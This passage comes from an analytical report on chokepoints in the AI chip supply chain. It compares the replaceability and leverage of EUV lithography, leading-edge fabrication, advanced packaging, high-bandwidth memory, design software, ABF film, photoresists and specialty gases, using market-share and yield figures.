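| Other suppliers' output | Stock at the start | Monthly shortfall | Time-to-survive | Time without enough | Production lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 months | 55% | 5.5 months | 6.5 months | 3.6 months' worth |
| Rises by half | 3 months | 32.5% | 9.2 months | 2.8 months | 0.9 months' worth |
| Unchanged | 6 months | 55% | 10.9 months | 1.1 months | 0.6 months' worth |
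| Doubles | 3 months | 10% | 30 months | None | None |

The HHI before the cut-off is 4,050 in every row, but the damage ranges from nothing to more than a quarter of a year's production. The model assumes that the country keeps its usual share of what the remaining suppliers make, which is optimistic. In a real shortage, other buyers would bid for the same goods, and the suppliers' own governments might keep some of them at home.

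Reviewers of AI supply chains have to distinguish between losing access to new chips and losing the use of existing ones. A data centre that can't buy new accelerators can keep running the ones it has, whereas a power station without gas shuts down. At first, the country can't add or replace accelerators, but its existing AI services continue. Using a chokepoint as leverage is therefore likely to work slowly against a country that already has many chips.

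A review also needs to identify which cut-offs to prepare for. Institut Montaigne's *The EU Semiconductor Geopolitical Risk Survey* presents the views of 55 representatives of the European chip industry on threats between 2026 and 2031. They gave a conflict in the Taiwan Strait the highest score of any single risk, 8.20, on a scale where 7.09 counted as "very threatening". These scores are opinions about events with few precedents, so they are more useful for choosing scenarios than for calculating probabilities.

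### Choosing a response

Stockpiles lengthen time-to-survive, and a second supplier that customers have already tested shortens time-to-recover. In the first row of the table, the country could avoid any loss by holding 6.6 months of stock or by cutting replacement time to about five and a half months. Stockpiling suits chemicals that keep well, but it is much less attractive for accelerators, which are expensive and soon out of date.

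The 100-day review focused mainly on building domestic capacity. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Supply Chain Disruptions Task Force* (2021) recommended that Congress provide at least $50 billion for chip manufacturing and research. The administration also announced a task force to deal with immediate shortages and promised better data sharing between chipmakers and their customers. Congress provided the money the following year in the CHIPS and Science Act.

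The 2023 assessment estimated that making chips in the United States may cost 30 to 45 per cent more than elsewhere. The 100-day review accepted that the country could not make everything itself, so it also recommended working with allies to increase supply.

Some of the review's other recommendations were more about leverage. According to King & Spalding, it called for the United States to coordinate with allied suppliers on export controls for critical chipmaking equipment and technology, partly to limit the advanced chipmaking abilities of "countries of concern". Officials had set out to find America's weak points, but mapping the industry also shows where other countries are vulnerable.

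### What reviews miss

A lot of the information reviewers need is confidential. The OECD has built a database of 1,433 fabs, mostly from commercial sources, but its agreements with the data providers allow it to publish only totals for whole economies, so readers can't use them to identify a single vulnerable plant. Contracts are even harder to see. One customer may have bought priority access to a foundry's output for years, and a government that doesn't know this could badly overestimate how much its own companies would receive in a shortage.

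Reviewers have less data on the stages of the supply chain further from the fab. The OECD's database does not yet include packaging plants, equipment or chemicals, though the organisation plans to add them. It probably also undercounts China's capacity, because Chinese fabs are less transparent and information about them arrives late. In surveys, a few large companies can dominate the results. Three companies accounted for 80 per cent of the Chinese-made chips that the mature-node survey identified.

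Maps of the industry also go out of date quickly. The OECD combined data from the third quarter of 2025 with datasets from 2023 and 2024. Of the fabs it lists, 107 were still planned or under construction, and some will open late, be smaller than planned or never open. Demand can change even faster than supply. The 100-day review came out in June 2021, seventeen months before the release of ChatGPT and the rush for accelerators that followed.

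Governments have tried to monitor supply chains continuously. Executive Order 14017 asked officials to plan for a new review every four years. MeriTalk's *New SCALE Tool Points to Chips Supply Chain Risks* describes the first, nearly 350-page review, for which officials used a Commerce Department tool that has 41 risk indicators and can compare industries. Such a tool can help officials decide where to look, but they still need to ask companies about the particular input.

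The European Union started monitoring in response to the same pandemic shortage. According to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, the European Commission proposed a Chips Act in February 2022, together with a recommendation on how member states should monitor the chip industry and deal with shortages. The act became law in 2023, and a board of member states and the Commission now coordinates crisis response. The Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), proposed in June 2026, would repeal and replace that law. Observers expected it to improve monitoring, among other things.

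## Chokepoints in lithography, fabrication, packaging and memory

Every AI accelerator in Rubin's class needs EUV lithography, leading-edge fabrication, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Very few companies supply each of these. The suppliers are in different countries, and some would take far longer to replace than others.

### EUV lithography

A lithography machine prints a chip's pattern with light, and the wavelength of that light limits how fine the pattern can be. Engineers estimate the limit with the Rayleigh criterion:

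smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how well the optics gather and focus light. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process, and good engineering can bring it down to around 0.3.

Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 365, 248 or 193 nanometres. The most advanced, called immersion machines, keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With k₁ at 0.3, they can print features of about 43 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so at the same k₁ a standard EUV machine with an aperture of 0.33 can print features of about 12 nanometres. ASML's newest model has an aperture of 0.55 and can print features of about 7 nanometres.

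Chipmakers can print features finer than the DUV limit through multiple patterning, which splits one layer's pattern across several masks and exposes the wafer several times. Each extra exposure adds processing steps and another chance of misalignment, so the chips cost more and a larger share of them fail. Chinese chipmakers, who can't buy EUV machines, rely on this method.

Advanced chips need both kinds of machine, because DUV prints most of the layers and EUV prints the finest ones. But only EUV depends on a single company. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, names Canon and Nikon of Japan as the company's main competitors in DUV and says that no one else makes EUV systems.

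EUV light is hard to produce. In ASML's machines, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin through a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light. The machine does this 50,000 times a second, so the droplets are only 1.4 millimetres apart.

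Focusing the light is just as difficult. Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air, as the German laser maker TRUMPF explains in *What EUV lithography is*. The light therefore has to travel through a vacuum and be focused with mirrors instead of lenses. A curved collector mirror gathers the light from the plasma. More mirrors direct it onto the reticle, which carries the pattern, and then shrink the image onto the wafer. Each mirror absorbs some of the light. If each of ten mirrors reflected 70 per cent, about the best available, less than 3 per cent of the light would reach the wafer. ASML does not disclose the actual figure, according to Heise's *EUV Lithography*.

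Because so much light is lost, the machine needs an extremely powerful laser and nearly perfect mirrors. ASML gets both from German companies. TRUMPF supplies the laser, and Carl Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of the mirrors and other critical optics, under an exclusive arrangement. ASML warns investors that if Zeiss could not produce optics for a long period, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". ASML says it buys about 80 per cent of its materials and parts from a network of suppliers.

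ASML also depends on the United States. It has factories in Wilton, Connecticut, and in San Diego, where it bought the light-source maker Cymer in 2013. An EUV machine assembled in the Netherlands therefore contains American parts as well as German ones.

A newcomer would need to reproduce this whole network, and it could not simply order mirrors from Zeiss. That would probably take more than a decade, judging by ASML's history. ASML says its latest light source took 25 years of engineering, and it shipped its first EUV system for high-volume production in 2018. Even increasing the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 took the company almost ten years, and it expects chipmakers to start using the new machines for high-volume production in 2027.

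ASML is also struggling to make enough machines. It had planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028, which would be an increase of roughly two-thirds over two years, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026). In October 2026 the company said that this would still not fully meet demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Money can't solve the problem quickly, because Zeiss and TRUMPF, both limits on ASML's growth according to Heise's *Lithography systems*, have to expand too.

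The Dutch government has the most direct legal power over EUV machines, since ASML needs an export licence to ship them. The United States also has legal power over ASML, which needs American licences for some products, and US rules limit the help that American staff can give to advanced fabs in China. Since November 2025, the European Union has also required licences for immersion DUV machines leaving any member state. Germany could in principle stop Zeiss or TRUMPF from supplying ASML, but this would halt production for every customer, so it would be a poor way to target one country.

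EUV machines are also unusually easy to track. ASML sold only 327 lithography systems in 2025, counting both EUV and DUV, and each needs regular service from its maker. A government that wanted a register of every EUV machine in the world could get most of it from ASML.

### Leading-edge fabrication

A company with EUV machines still has to learn how to make chips with them. The usual measure of success is yield. A simple model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random:

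yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

The same defects spoil a much larger share of large dies than of small ones, because each large die covers more of the wafer. The table compares a small die, such as a phone processor, with a very large one like those in accelerators.

| Defects per square centimetre | Yield of a 1 cm² die | Yield of an 8 cm² die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |
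| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |

A foundry with 0.2 defects per square centimetre could do decent business in phone chips and still be a bad choice for AI. On a $20,000 wafer with 60 large dies, each working die costs about $740 at a yield of 45 per cent. At 20 per cent it costs about $1,670, and the customer gets fewer than half as many. (Designers soften the problem by adding spare circuits and switching off faulty parts, so real yields of usable dies are higher than the model suggests.)

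Fabs lower their defect rates mostly through practice. If each of a thousand steps in a process ruins one die in a thousand, only 37 per cent of dies survive. If each step ruins one in ten thousand, 90 per cent do. Engineers have to find out which steps are causing trouble, change them and wait for the results. A wafer spends about three months in the fab, so learning is slow. ASML advertises an inspection machine that can reveal some defects up to six weeks earlier than the electrical tests at the end of the line.

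A foundry with more customers processes more wafers, which gives it more chances to learn how to improve yields. Better yields then attract more customers. This cycle helps explain why TSMC makes, by Epoch AI's estimate, about 90 per cent of the world's chips at the "3 nm" to "5 nm" nodes. That share alone gives this market a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 8,100.

#### Samsung and Intel

Samsung and Intel are the only other companies near the leading edge (Schaub, Sreedharan and Zhang, 2024, *AI Ascendancy*). The two companies have quite different strengths.

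Samsung has long made chips for other companies, and it also makes HBM and does advanced packaging, so in principle it could produce a complete accelerator by itself. It started "3 nm" production in mid-2022, about six months before TSMC. Most of the largest customers still stayed with TSMC, which press reports attributed to low yields at Samsung.

Intel has decades of experience in making its own processors but much less in making other companies' designs. A foundry has to give customers detailed rules and tested building blocks for its process, and persuade them that their orders won't come second to its own products. Intel said in October 2025 that its most advanced process, 18A, was running in Arizona. Intel's advantage for the US government is that its head office and most advanced fabs are in the United States. The government agreed in 2025 to take a stake of about 10 per cent in the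 company.

Neither Samsung nor Intel could quickly take over TSMC's work, even if they had idle fabs. A chip designed for TSMC's process can't be made unchanged at either company, because their design rules for transistors and wiring are different. Engineers have to redo the physical layout, check it, order new masks and test the first chips, which can take a year or more. A customer that wants a backup for TSMC has to pay for much of this work in advance.

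#### The Arizona plants

TSMC is also building fabs in Arizona, where it began construction in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024. This took more than three years even though TSMC already had the process, the customers and the money. A company without those advantages would presumably need longer.

TSMC's first Arizona fab uses its "4 nm" process, the process family used for NVIDIA's Blackwell. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, the Arizona fab could keep making dies for Blackwell accelerators but not for Rubin, which uses a "3 nm" process that TSMC planned to bring to a second Arizona fab in 2027. In 2025, dies made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, so a blockade of Taiwan would have left the United States unable to turn them into accelerators.

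TSMC's American plants will matter more as the company expands them. Cytera (2026) reports in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* that TSMC plans to spend $165 billion on the expansion. He expects the United States to gain leading-edge capacity while Taiwan remains central to chipmaking. That seems right for now, because TSMC develops its new processes in Taiwan and introduces them there first. The new fabs also need people who can run the equipment, and ASML opened a technical training academy in Phoenix in 2025.

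Taiwan's government has the strongest legal authority over TSMC. Most of the company's fabs are in Taiwan, and the government licenses exports of strategic goods and reviews large foreign investments by Taiwanese companies. The United States has authority over TSMC's Arizona site and many of its customers. It can also set conditions on chips made in Taiwan because it has authority over some of the machines and software that TSMC uses.

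### Advanced packaging

TSMC's CoWoS technology places the processor dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer. The metal bumps that join them to the interposer are far smaller and closer together than those in ordinary packaging, so thousands of short wires can run from each memory stack to the processor.

The main difficulty in packaging is size. A lithography machine can expose at most about 858 square millimetres in one shot, an area known as the reticle limit, but an interposer that holds two big dies and eight memory stacks has to be several times larger. A large package can also warp and pull its joints apart because its materials expand at different rates when heated. TSMC now mass-produces packages 5.5 times the reticle limit and plans to offer ones 14 times the limit before 2029, according to Wallstreetcn's *TSMC's "Mr. CoWoS"* (2026).

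Larger packages also use up capacity faster. The industry counts packaging capacity in wafers per month, and by area alone a 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most 14 packages at 5.5 times the reticle limit, or five at 14 times the limit. A packaging plant that switched from the smaller size to the larger could therefore double its wafer capacity and still produce fewer accelerators, although each would be more powerful.

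#### Why packaging held back accelerators

For several years packaging limited how many accelerators the industry could produce. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and of its HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor wafers.

The difference matters because AI companies can outbid other buyers for a shared resource. Phones and laptops used most of the advanced wafers, so an AI chip designer that wanted more could offer TSMC a higher price. Other buyers used little CoWoS capacity, so TSMC had to build more to meet AI demand. Epoch AI inferred these shares from sales figures and chip specifications because the companies don't publish them, but the gap between 90 and 12 per cent is too wide for moderate errors to change the conclusion.

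TSMC expanded very quickly. The table's figures for 2023 to 2025 are the ones Epoch AI used, and the 2026 figure is an estimate reported by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm.

| Year | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 120,000–140,000 |

Outside packaging contractors could add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which would leave TSMC with around 70 per cent of the total. TrendForce describes these contractors as a second supply chain that emerged because TSMC could not meet demand, and expects the severe shortage to start easing by 2027.

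The tightest limit on AI chip supply has already changed. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* identifies TSMC's "3 nm" wafers and memory as two of the biggest constraints on AI in 2026. Accelerator designers have been moving to that node, so the spare wafers they could once buy from other industries have become scarce. Jun He, who runs advanced packaging at TSMC, said in August 2026 that the gap in CoWoS supply was narrowing and that he expected substrates, the boards underneath the package, to become the worst shortage after memory.

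#### Who else could do it

The speed of this expansion suggests that packaging is easier to replace than fabrication. Packaging plants can use much older lithography. ASML's first machine designed for advanced packaging, shipped in 2025, uses 365-nanometre light, as do machines from Canon and Nikon. Samsung and Intel also have their own packaging technologies.

A newcomer to advanced packaging would need a year or two, and probably longer without experience. It would have to learn to control warping and join thousands of bumps without a fault. Its customers would also want long trials before risking finished dies and expensive memory on a large order.

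Taiwan has the most legal power over advanced packaging, as it does over fabrication, because TSMC does most of its advanced packaging there. American officials are trying to reduce US dependence on Taiwan for this stage. Cytera describes $874 million in proposed US awards announced in July 2026, including up to $140 million for Multibeam, which is developing equipment to stack and connect chips. In a separate project, US-JOINT, 12 American and Japanese firms are developing new packaging methods. Both efforts are mainly research, so they won't add much capacity soon.

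### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) starts out as ordinary DRAM. While the wafer is still at full thickness, the maker etches thousands of tiny holes into each die and fills them with copper to form vertical wires called through-silicon vias. It then grinds down the back of the wafer until the silicon is thinner than a human hair and the copper shows through. Finally, it stacks the dies on top of a control die and joins their wires. Each Rubin GPU has eight 36-gigabyte stacks, typically with twelve memory dies each, so one GPU needs about 96 working DRAM dies.

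One bad layer can spoil a whole stack of twelve dies, so small faults are expensive. If each die has a 99 per cent chance of joining correctly, about 89 per cent of stacks will work. At 98 per cent, the figure drops to about 78 per cent.

Only three companies sell HBM in large quantities. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives their shares of revenue in the second quarter of each year:

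| Company | Head office | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | South Korea | 64% | 50% |
| Samsung | South Korea | 15% | 33% |
| Micron | United States | 21% | 18% |

The market became less concentrated by company over that year, and its index fell from about 4,760 to 3,910. But it became more concentrated by country of head office, because Samsung took some of its gains from Micron. South Korea's share rose from 79 to 83 per cent, and the index by country rose from about 6,680 to 7,210. Buyers are therefore less exposed than in 2025 to trouble at a single company, but slightly more exposed to a conflict in Korea.

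Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. The investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Bernstein based these estimates on South Korean export statistics for the regions where each company has its plants. The method is rough, but if a bank can estimate the flow of HBM from public trade figures, a government with full customs records could probably track it quite closely.

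Samsung, an established DRAM maker, more than doubled its market share in a year, so the three existing companies can partly stand in for one another. A newcomer would take longer because it would have to master advanced DRAM and then stacking before passing each customer's tests. Even SK hynix, the market leader, had trouble with data signals in HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. The problem delayed customer approval and pushed full production back to the third quarter of 2026.

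#### The 2026 memory shortage

The shortage began when memory prices collapsed in 2023 and manufacturers then added only moderate capacity, according to ASML. Demand from AI data centres then surged, and by the end of 2025 memory prices were at their highest in at least a decade.

HBM made the shortage worse because it competes with conventional DRAM for the same wafers. Micron has estimated that a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of conventional DRAM. When manufacturers moved production to HBM, the supply of conventional DRAM tightened. S&P Global (2026) reported in March that analysts expected SK hynix's average price for conventional DRAM to rise 265 per cent over the year and its revenue from those chips to rise 362 per cent. Those figures imply that the company would ship only about 27 per cent more conventional DRAM, so most of the extra revenue would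 come from higher prices.

Higher prices for conventional DRAM then made HBM less attractive to produce. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found HBM selling at close to the same price as conventional DRAM. If the two sell for the same price per gigabyte but HBM uses three times as much wafer, a manufacturer earns far more per wafer from conventional DRAM. SK hynix did move some capacity back to conventional DRAM in 2026, though the reason given was its delay with HBM4. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecasts a sharp rise in HBM prices in 2027, which is consistent with AI companies having to pay more to regain wafer capacity.

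The shortage was still getting worse in late 2026, but more slowly. DRAM revenue rose 24.5 per cent in the third quarter to more than $192 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). TrendForce expected contract prices, including those for HBM, to rise another 15 to 20 per cent in the fourth quarter (박, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, 2026). Long-term contracts with price caps covered about half of all purchases. The large American cloud companies had signed such contracts and then ordered more.

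If these contracts reserve most of the output for the largest buyers for several years, a smaller country's national computing project that places its first order during a shortage may get very little, even if all three makers are in friendly countries.

South Korea has the main legal power over high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its law protects advanced memory techniques as national core technologies, and companies must get the government's approval, or at least notify it, before transferring them abroad. The United States has authority over Micron, and in December 2024 it extended its export controls to HBM made in other countries with American technology.

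### Ranking the four stages

The table ranks the stages by how hard their suppliers would be to replace. The times are rough judgements for a newcomer with plenty of money, based on how long ASML, TSMC and the memory makers themselves needed.

| Rank | Stage | Largest supplier's share | HHI by company | Time for a newcomer to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | More than ten years |
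| 2 | Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, about 90% | At least 8,100 | Five years or more |
| 3 | HBM | SK hynix, 50% | About 3,900 | Three to five years |
| 4 | Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 70% | At least 4,900 | One to three years |

EUV lithography is clearly the strongest chokepoint. It has one supplier, that supplier has only one source of optics, and no other company sells a close substitute. Leading-edge fabrication comes second because Samsung and Intel already have advanced fabs and EUV machines, so a replacement would not start from nothing.

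The order of the last two, HBM and packaging, is debatable. Packaging would rank higher on market share alone, since TSMC has a larger share of it than any memory maker has of HBM. HBM ranks higher here because a new supplier needs an advanced DRAM fab, which takes years to build and get working, whereas packaging capacity has roughly doubled every year since 2023.

The ranking is very different when judged by how soon a cut-off would hurt. If ASML stopped selling EUV machines, chip production would continue because fabs would keep using the machines they have. About 95 per cent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Output would stop growing as planned, and would fall only as machines broke down without spare parts and service. If HBM deliveries or packaging stopped, the supply of new accelerators would run out in about two months, since packaging takes place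 roughly eight weeks before a chip ships. EUV is therefore the best of the four for limiting what another country can build over the next decade. A government that mainly fears a sudden loss of accelerators has more reason to worry about Taiwan and South Korea than about the Netherlands.

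## Chokepoints in chip design, materials and gases

An AI accelerator also depends on inputs that cost far less than a fab or a lithography machine. Chip designers need specialised software, and fabs and packaging plants need films, resists and gases every day. American firms lead in design, Japanese firms in packaging film and resists, and Chinese firms in several gases and metals.

### Design software

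Engineers describe what a circuit should do in a special programming language. Electronic design automation (EDA) software converts that description into logic gates (small groups of transistors that each perform one operation), positions the gates and routes the wires between them. It then checks that signals will arrive on time and that the layout follows the foundry's rules.

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA together hold roughly three-quarters of the world market for chip design software. One reason is that few companies will risk an unproven tool to save on licence fees, because a set of masks for a leading-edge chip costs tens of millions of dollars and replacing a faulty chip takes months.

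Foundries add another barrier for new EDA vendors. For each process, a foundry gives designers a confidential package of rules and models called a process design kit. It also tests the main EDA tools against the process while the process is still being developed. A new vendor needs the same early access to make its tool work, but a foundry has little reason to spend engineers' time on a tool that none of its customers use.

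The United States has jurisdiction over all three firms. Synopsys and Cadence are based in California. Siemens EDA belongs to a German group, but it grew out of an Oregon company, Mentor Graphics, and still does much of its work in the United States. Chinese vendors such as Empyrean sell tools for some steps but offer much less for leading-edge chips.

Cutting a country off from EDA software would take effect slowly. Its fabs could keep making chips that were already designed, and its designers could use their installed tools until the licences ran out. The damage would come with the next manufacturing process, because the designers would have no tools updated for it.

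### What Arm licenses

Arm's main asset is an instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out. Programming tools translate software into those commands, so a program prepared for Arm processors won't run directly on a chip with a different instruction set. Arm usually charges an upfront fee and a royalty on every chip sold, whether the customer licenses a complete core or, like NVIDIA for Vera, only the instruction set.

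Nearly every smartphone has an Arm-based processor, but Arm matters less to AI accelerators. Arm's technology is in the general-purpose processor that sits next to a Rubin GPU, prepares data and hands out work. The parts of the GPU that do the AI arithmetic do not use Arm's instruction set. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also designed Arm-based processors for their data centres.

Arm's instruction set has substitutes. Intel and AMD sell processors with the older x86 instruction set, and NVIDIA has long sold accelerator systems that use them. RISC-V is free to adopt, though much less data-centre software supports it. If Arm stopped licensing to a company, that company would face a costly redesign and have to convert its software, but it could still build an AI data centre. Arm would be a complicated source of leverage for the British government because its head office is in Cambridge, England,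 but the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of it.

Control of Arm would still have given one chip company leverage over its rivals. NVIDIA agreed to buy Arm in 2020 but abandoned the deal in early 2022, after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it.

### NVIDIA's software and networks

NVIDIA had more than 80 per cent of the market for GPUs that train and run large AI models, according to a 2025 OECD report cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Urged to Diversify Chip Production as Nvidia Reliance Raises Risks*. The article covers a commentary by JP Schnapper-Casteras that the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published on 2 December 2026. Schnapper-Casteras argues that customers find it hard to leave NVIDIA because its chips, software and network equipment work as one system.

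NVIDIA introduced its CUDA software in the 2000s so that programmers could use its graphics chips for other calculations. CUDA includes libraries of finely tuned routines for common tasks, such as multiplying large tables of numbers, and AI developers have spent years building on them. Most developers now write in a more general framework such as PyTorch, which can run on several makers' chips, but the routines that determine how fast a model runs often need rewriting for each maker's chips.

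Networking makes it harder still to compete with NVIDIA. The company sells the links that join the 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack, and since buying the network company Mellanox in 2020 it has also sold much of the equipment that connects racks. A rival therefore has to match the speed of a whole cluster, not just one chip.

The largest buyers of computing power have the most reason to switch from NVIDIA's chips, because switching makes sense only if the savings exceed the cost of rewriting software. Suppose another chip cuts computing costs by 20 per cent and the rewrite takes 200 engineers at $500,000 each, or $100 million. A laboratory that spends $10 billion a year on compute would save $2 billion a year and recover the cost in under three weeks. A start-up that spends $5 million a year would save only $1 million, enough to pay for two of the 200 engineers.

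Several AI developers have partly reduced their reliance on NVIDIA. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. Anthropic uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs, and Amazon announced that it had built Anthropic a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium chips. Microsoft and Meta have also designed accelerators, and OpenAI is developing one with Broadcom. By late 2026, therefore, a developer with enough money could build a leading model without NVIDIA chips.

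The OECD's 80 per cent figure covers only GPUs, so it doesn't reflect this change. It excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which the two companies mostly use in their own data centres. NVIDIA's share of all AI compute must therefore be lower than its share of GPUs.

For everyone else, NVIDIA's position was still strong. Schnapper-Casteras, who is also a lawyer for a venture capital firm that invests in AI, wants Congress to fund common standards and tools for moving programs off CUDA, which would help smaller customers that can't pay for this themselves. A chip shortage also helps NVIDIA, because buyers who can't get enough of any accelerator have little reason to turn NVIDIA's away. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, published in May 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, found that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute.

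Custom chips also depend on the chokepoints further up the chain. Google's and Amazon's accelerators need advanced fabrication, packaging and high-bandwidth memory just as NVIDIA's do. However, custom chips make oversight slightly harder. A government could use NVIDIA's sales records to find out who bought the company's GPUs, but there is no sale to record when Google designs a chip for itself and installs it in its own building. To include those chips, a register of accelerators would need records from the foundry or from Google.

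### The film under the chip

이 (2026), in *[반도체 진주, 일본서 캔다] 아지노모토 ①버릴 뻔한 조미료 부산물, AI 칩 떠받치다*, points out that NVIDIA's GPUs and the big technology companies' own chips all sit on package substrates built from the same film, Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF). Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company best known for seasoning, has sold it since 1999.

A substrate connects the thousands of closely packed contacts under a chip to the more widely spaced contacts on a circuit board. The connections run through many layers of copper wiring, which would short-circuit without insulation between them. The substrate maker lays down a sheet of ABF, drills tiny holes in it with a laser, plates copper wiring on top and repeats the process. Manufacturers used to paint on an insulating ink instead. According to Diamond Online, a Japanese business publication, the ink went on unevenly, which lowered yields, and its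 solvents made factories unpleasant to work in.

AI chips need a lot of film because their packages are wide and have many layers. For illustration, a substrate 50 millimetres square with 12 layers of film uses about 300 square centimetres, while one 100 millimetres square with 20 layers uses about 2,000, nearly seven times as much.

Ajinomoto is usually said to have more than 95 per cent of the market, a figure that appears to come from the company's own disclosures. TrendForce applies the figure to film for GPU and CPU substrates, while Diamond Online applies it to insulating layers in chip packages generally. GII Research, which sells market reports, puts Ajinomoto's share at 96.4 per cent and estimates that Japan makes 98.7 per cent of the film. A 96.4 per cent share gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of at least 9,290, higher than the minimum for leading-edge fabrication.

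Expanding production costs little by the standards of the chip industry. Ajinomoto planned to invest at least 25 billion yen, about $166 million, to raise capacity by 50 per cent by 2030. Building a new site takes much longer. The company's third ABF plant is due to open in 2032, four years after construction starts.

Demand has grown faster. Ajinomoto told substrate makers it would charge 30 per cent more for ABF film from the third quarter of 2026 (DIGITIMES, *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%*). Wang (2026) reported in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* that NVIDIA, AMD and large cloud companies had reserved substrate capacity through 2028 and were pressing suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030.

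Ajinomoto has some reason not to exploit its monopoly fully. An executive named Nakamura warned that high prices could encourage customers to develop packages without ABF, according to Digital Today. Glass is the leading alternative, but the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects that glass packages, which could arrive by 2028, would probably still use ABF. Ajinomoto thinks substrate makers' capacity is a more likely bottleneck than the supply of ABF, which is consistent with TSMC's forecast of a substrate shortage.

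China is especially exposed because it makes less than 5 per cent of the ABF chip packaging film it needs. In August 2026, Ajinomoto reportedly told customers there that it would cut their supply by 30 per cent (James, 2026, *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*). A cut of that size would remove roughly a quarter of China's film. Chinese producers were trying to get substitutes approved.

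### Photoresists

Each wavelength of lithography light needs its own photoresist, and a fab adjusts its exposure and etching steps to suit the particular photoresist it uses. Even a good substitute therefore needs months of trials.

Japan dominates the photoresist market, above all in resists for EUV lithography. Besides JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Strategy for Industry names Shin-Etsu of Japan and Merck of Germany as main producers. A Japanese state-backed fund bought JSR in 2024, which gives Japan's government a say as an owner as well as a regulator.

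A problem at one supplier can be very expensive. In early 2019 TSMC discovered that a fab had used a contaminated batch of photoresist. It had to scrap wafers and estimated that it would lose about $550 million in revenue that quarter, far more than the resist was worth. Fabs can't protect themselves with large stocks, because most resists keep for only months.

### Gases

Fabs rely heavily on gases to make chips. Silane leaves thin films of silicon on the wafer, fluorine-based gases etch material away, and arsine supplies the arsenic that changes how silicon conducts electricity. Nitrogen keeps the surroundings clean, and fabs need so much of it that a gas company usually builds a plant next door to separate it from air. Most of the other gases arrive by ship or lorry.

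In November 2026, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, published *No Gas, No Chips*, by the historian Chris Miller and Carl Jackson, a veteran of the gas industry. The study maps the chokepoints in the supply of specialty gases and chemicals. Miller and Jackson value this business at roughly $5 billion and the chip industry that depends on it at $1 trillion. They find that production of the gases central to leading-edge chips is heavily concentrated, and they treat China's leverage as the main danger.

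ChinaTalk's *The Chemistry of Chips*, an interview with both men, explains how that concentration arises. Several important gases are made from the same rock, fluorspar, and China has about 70 per cent of the world's supply. Chemical plants turn fluorspar into hydrofluoric acid, mostly for other industries. A few specialists purify a small part of the acid for chipmaking, from 99.9 per cent to at least 99.9999 per cent. Some of the acid becomes fluorine and then gases such as nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃), which fabs use to clean the inside of their machines.

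Chinese provinces competed to build NF₃ plants with state support, which led to overcapacity. According to Jackson, one Chinese producer can make 55,000 tonnes a year, while the whole country needs about 8,000. He says Taiwan is "100% reliant" on Chinese supply chains and that its fabs would shut down if China restricted NF₃.

That is probably too strong, at least as a description of what Taiwan buys directly. In the same interview, Jackson says that a typical fab gets its gases from everywhere except, probably, China. The two statements are consistent if Taiwan's suppliers in other countries use Chinese raw materials. Few fabs would know if this were so, because buyers rarely trace a gas back more than a step or two.

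In 2024, an explosion closed an NF₃ plant in Japan, and customers switched to other suppliers with little disruption because NF₃ was plentiful. But much of the spare capacity is in China, and a Chinese export ban would remove it from the market. The market would therefore cope much less well with a ban than it did with the explosion, so the accident does not show that the danger is small.

#### Tungsten hexafluoride

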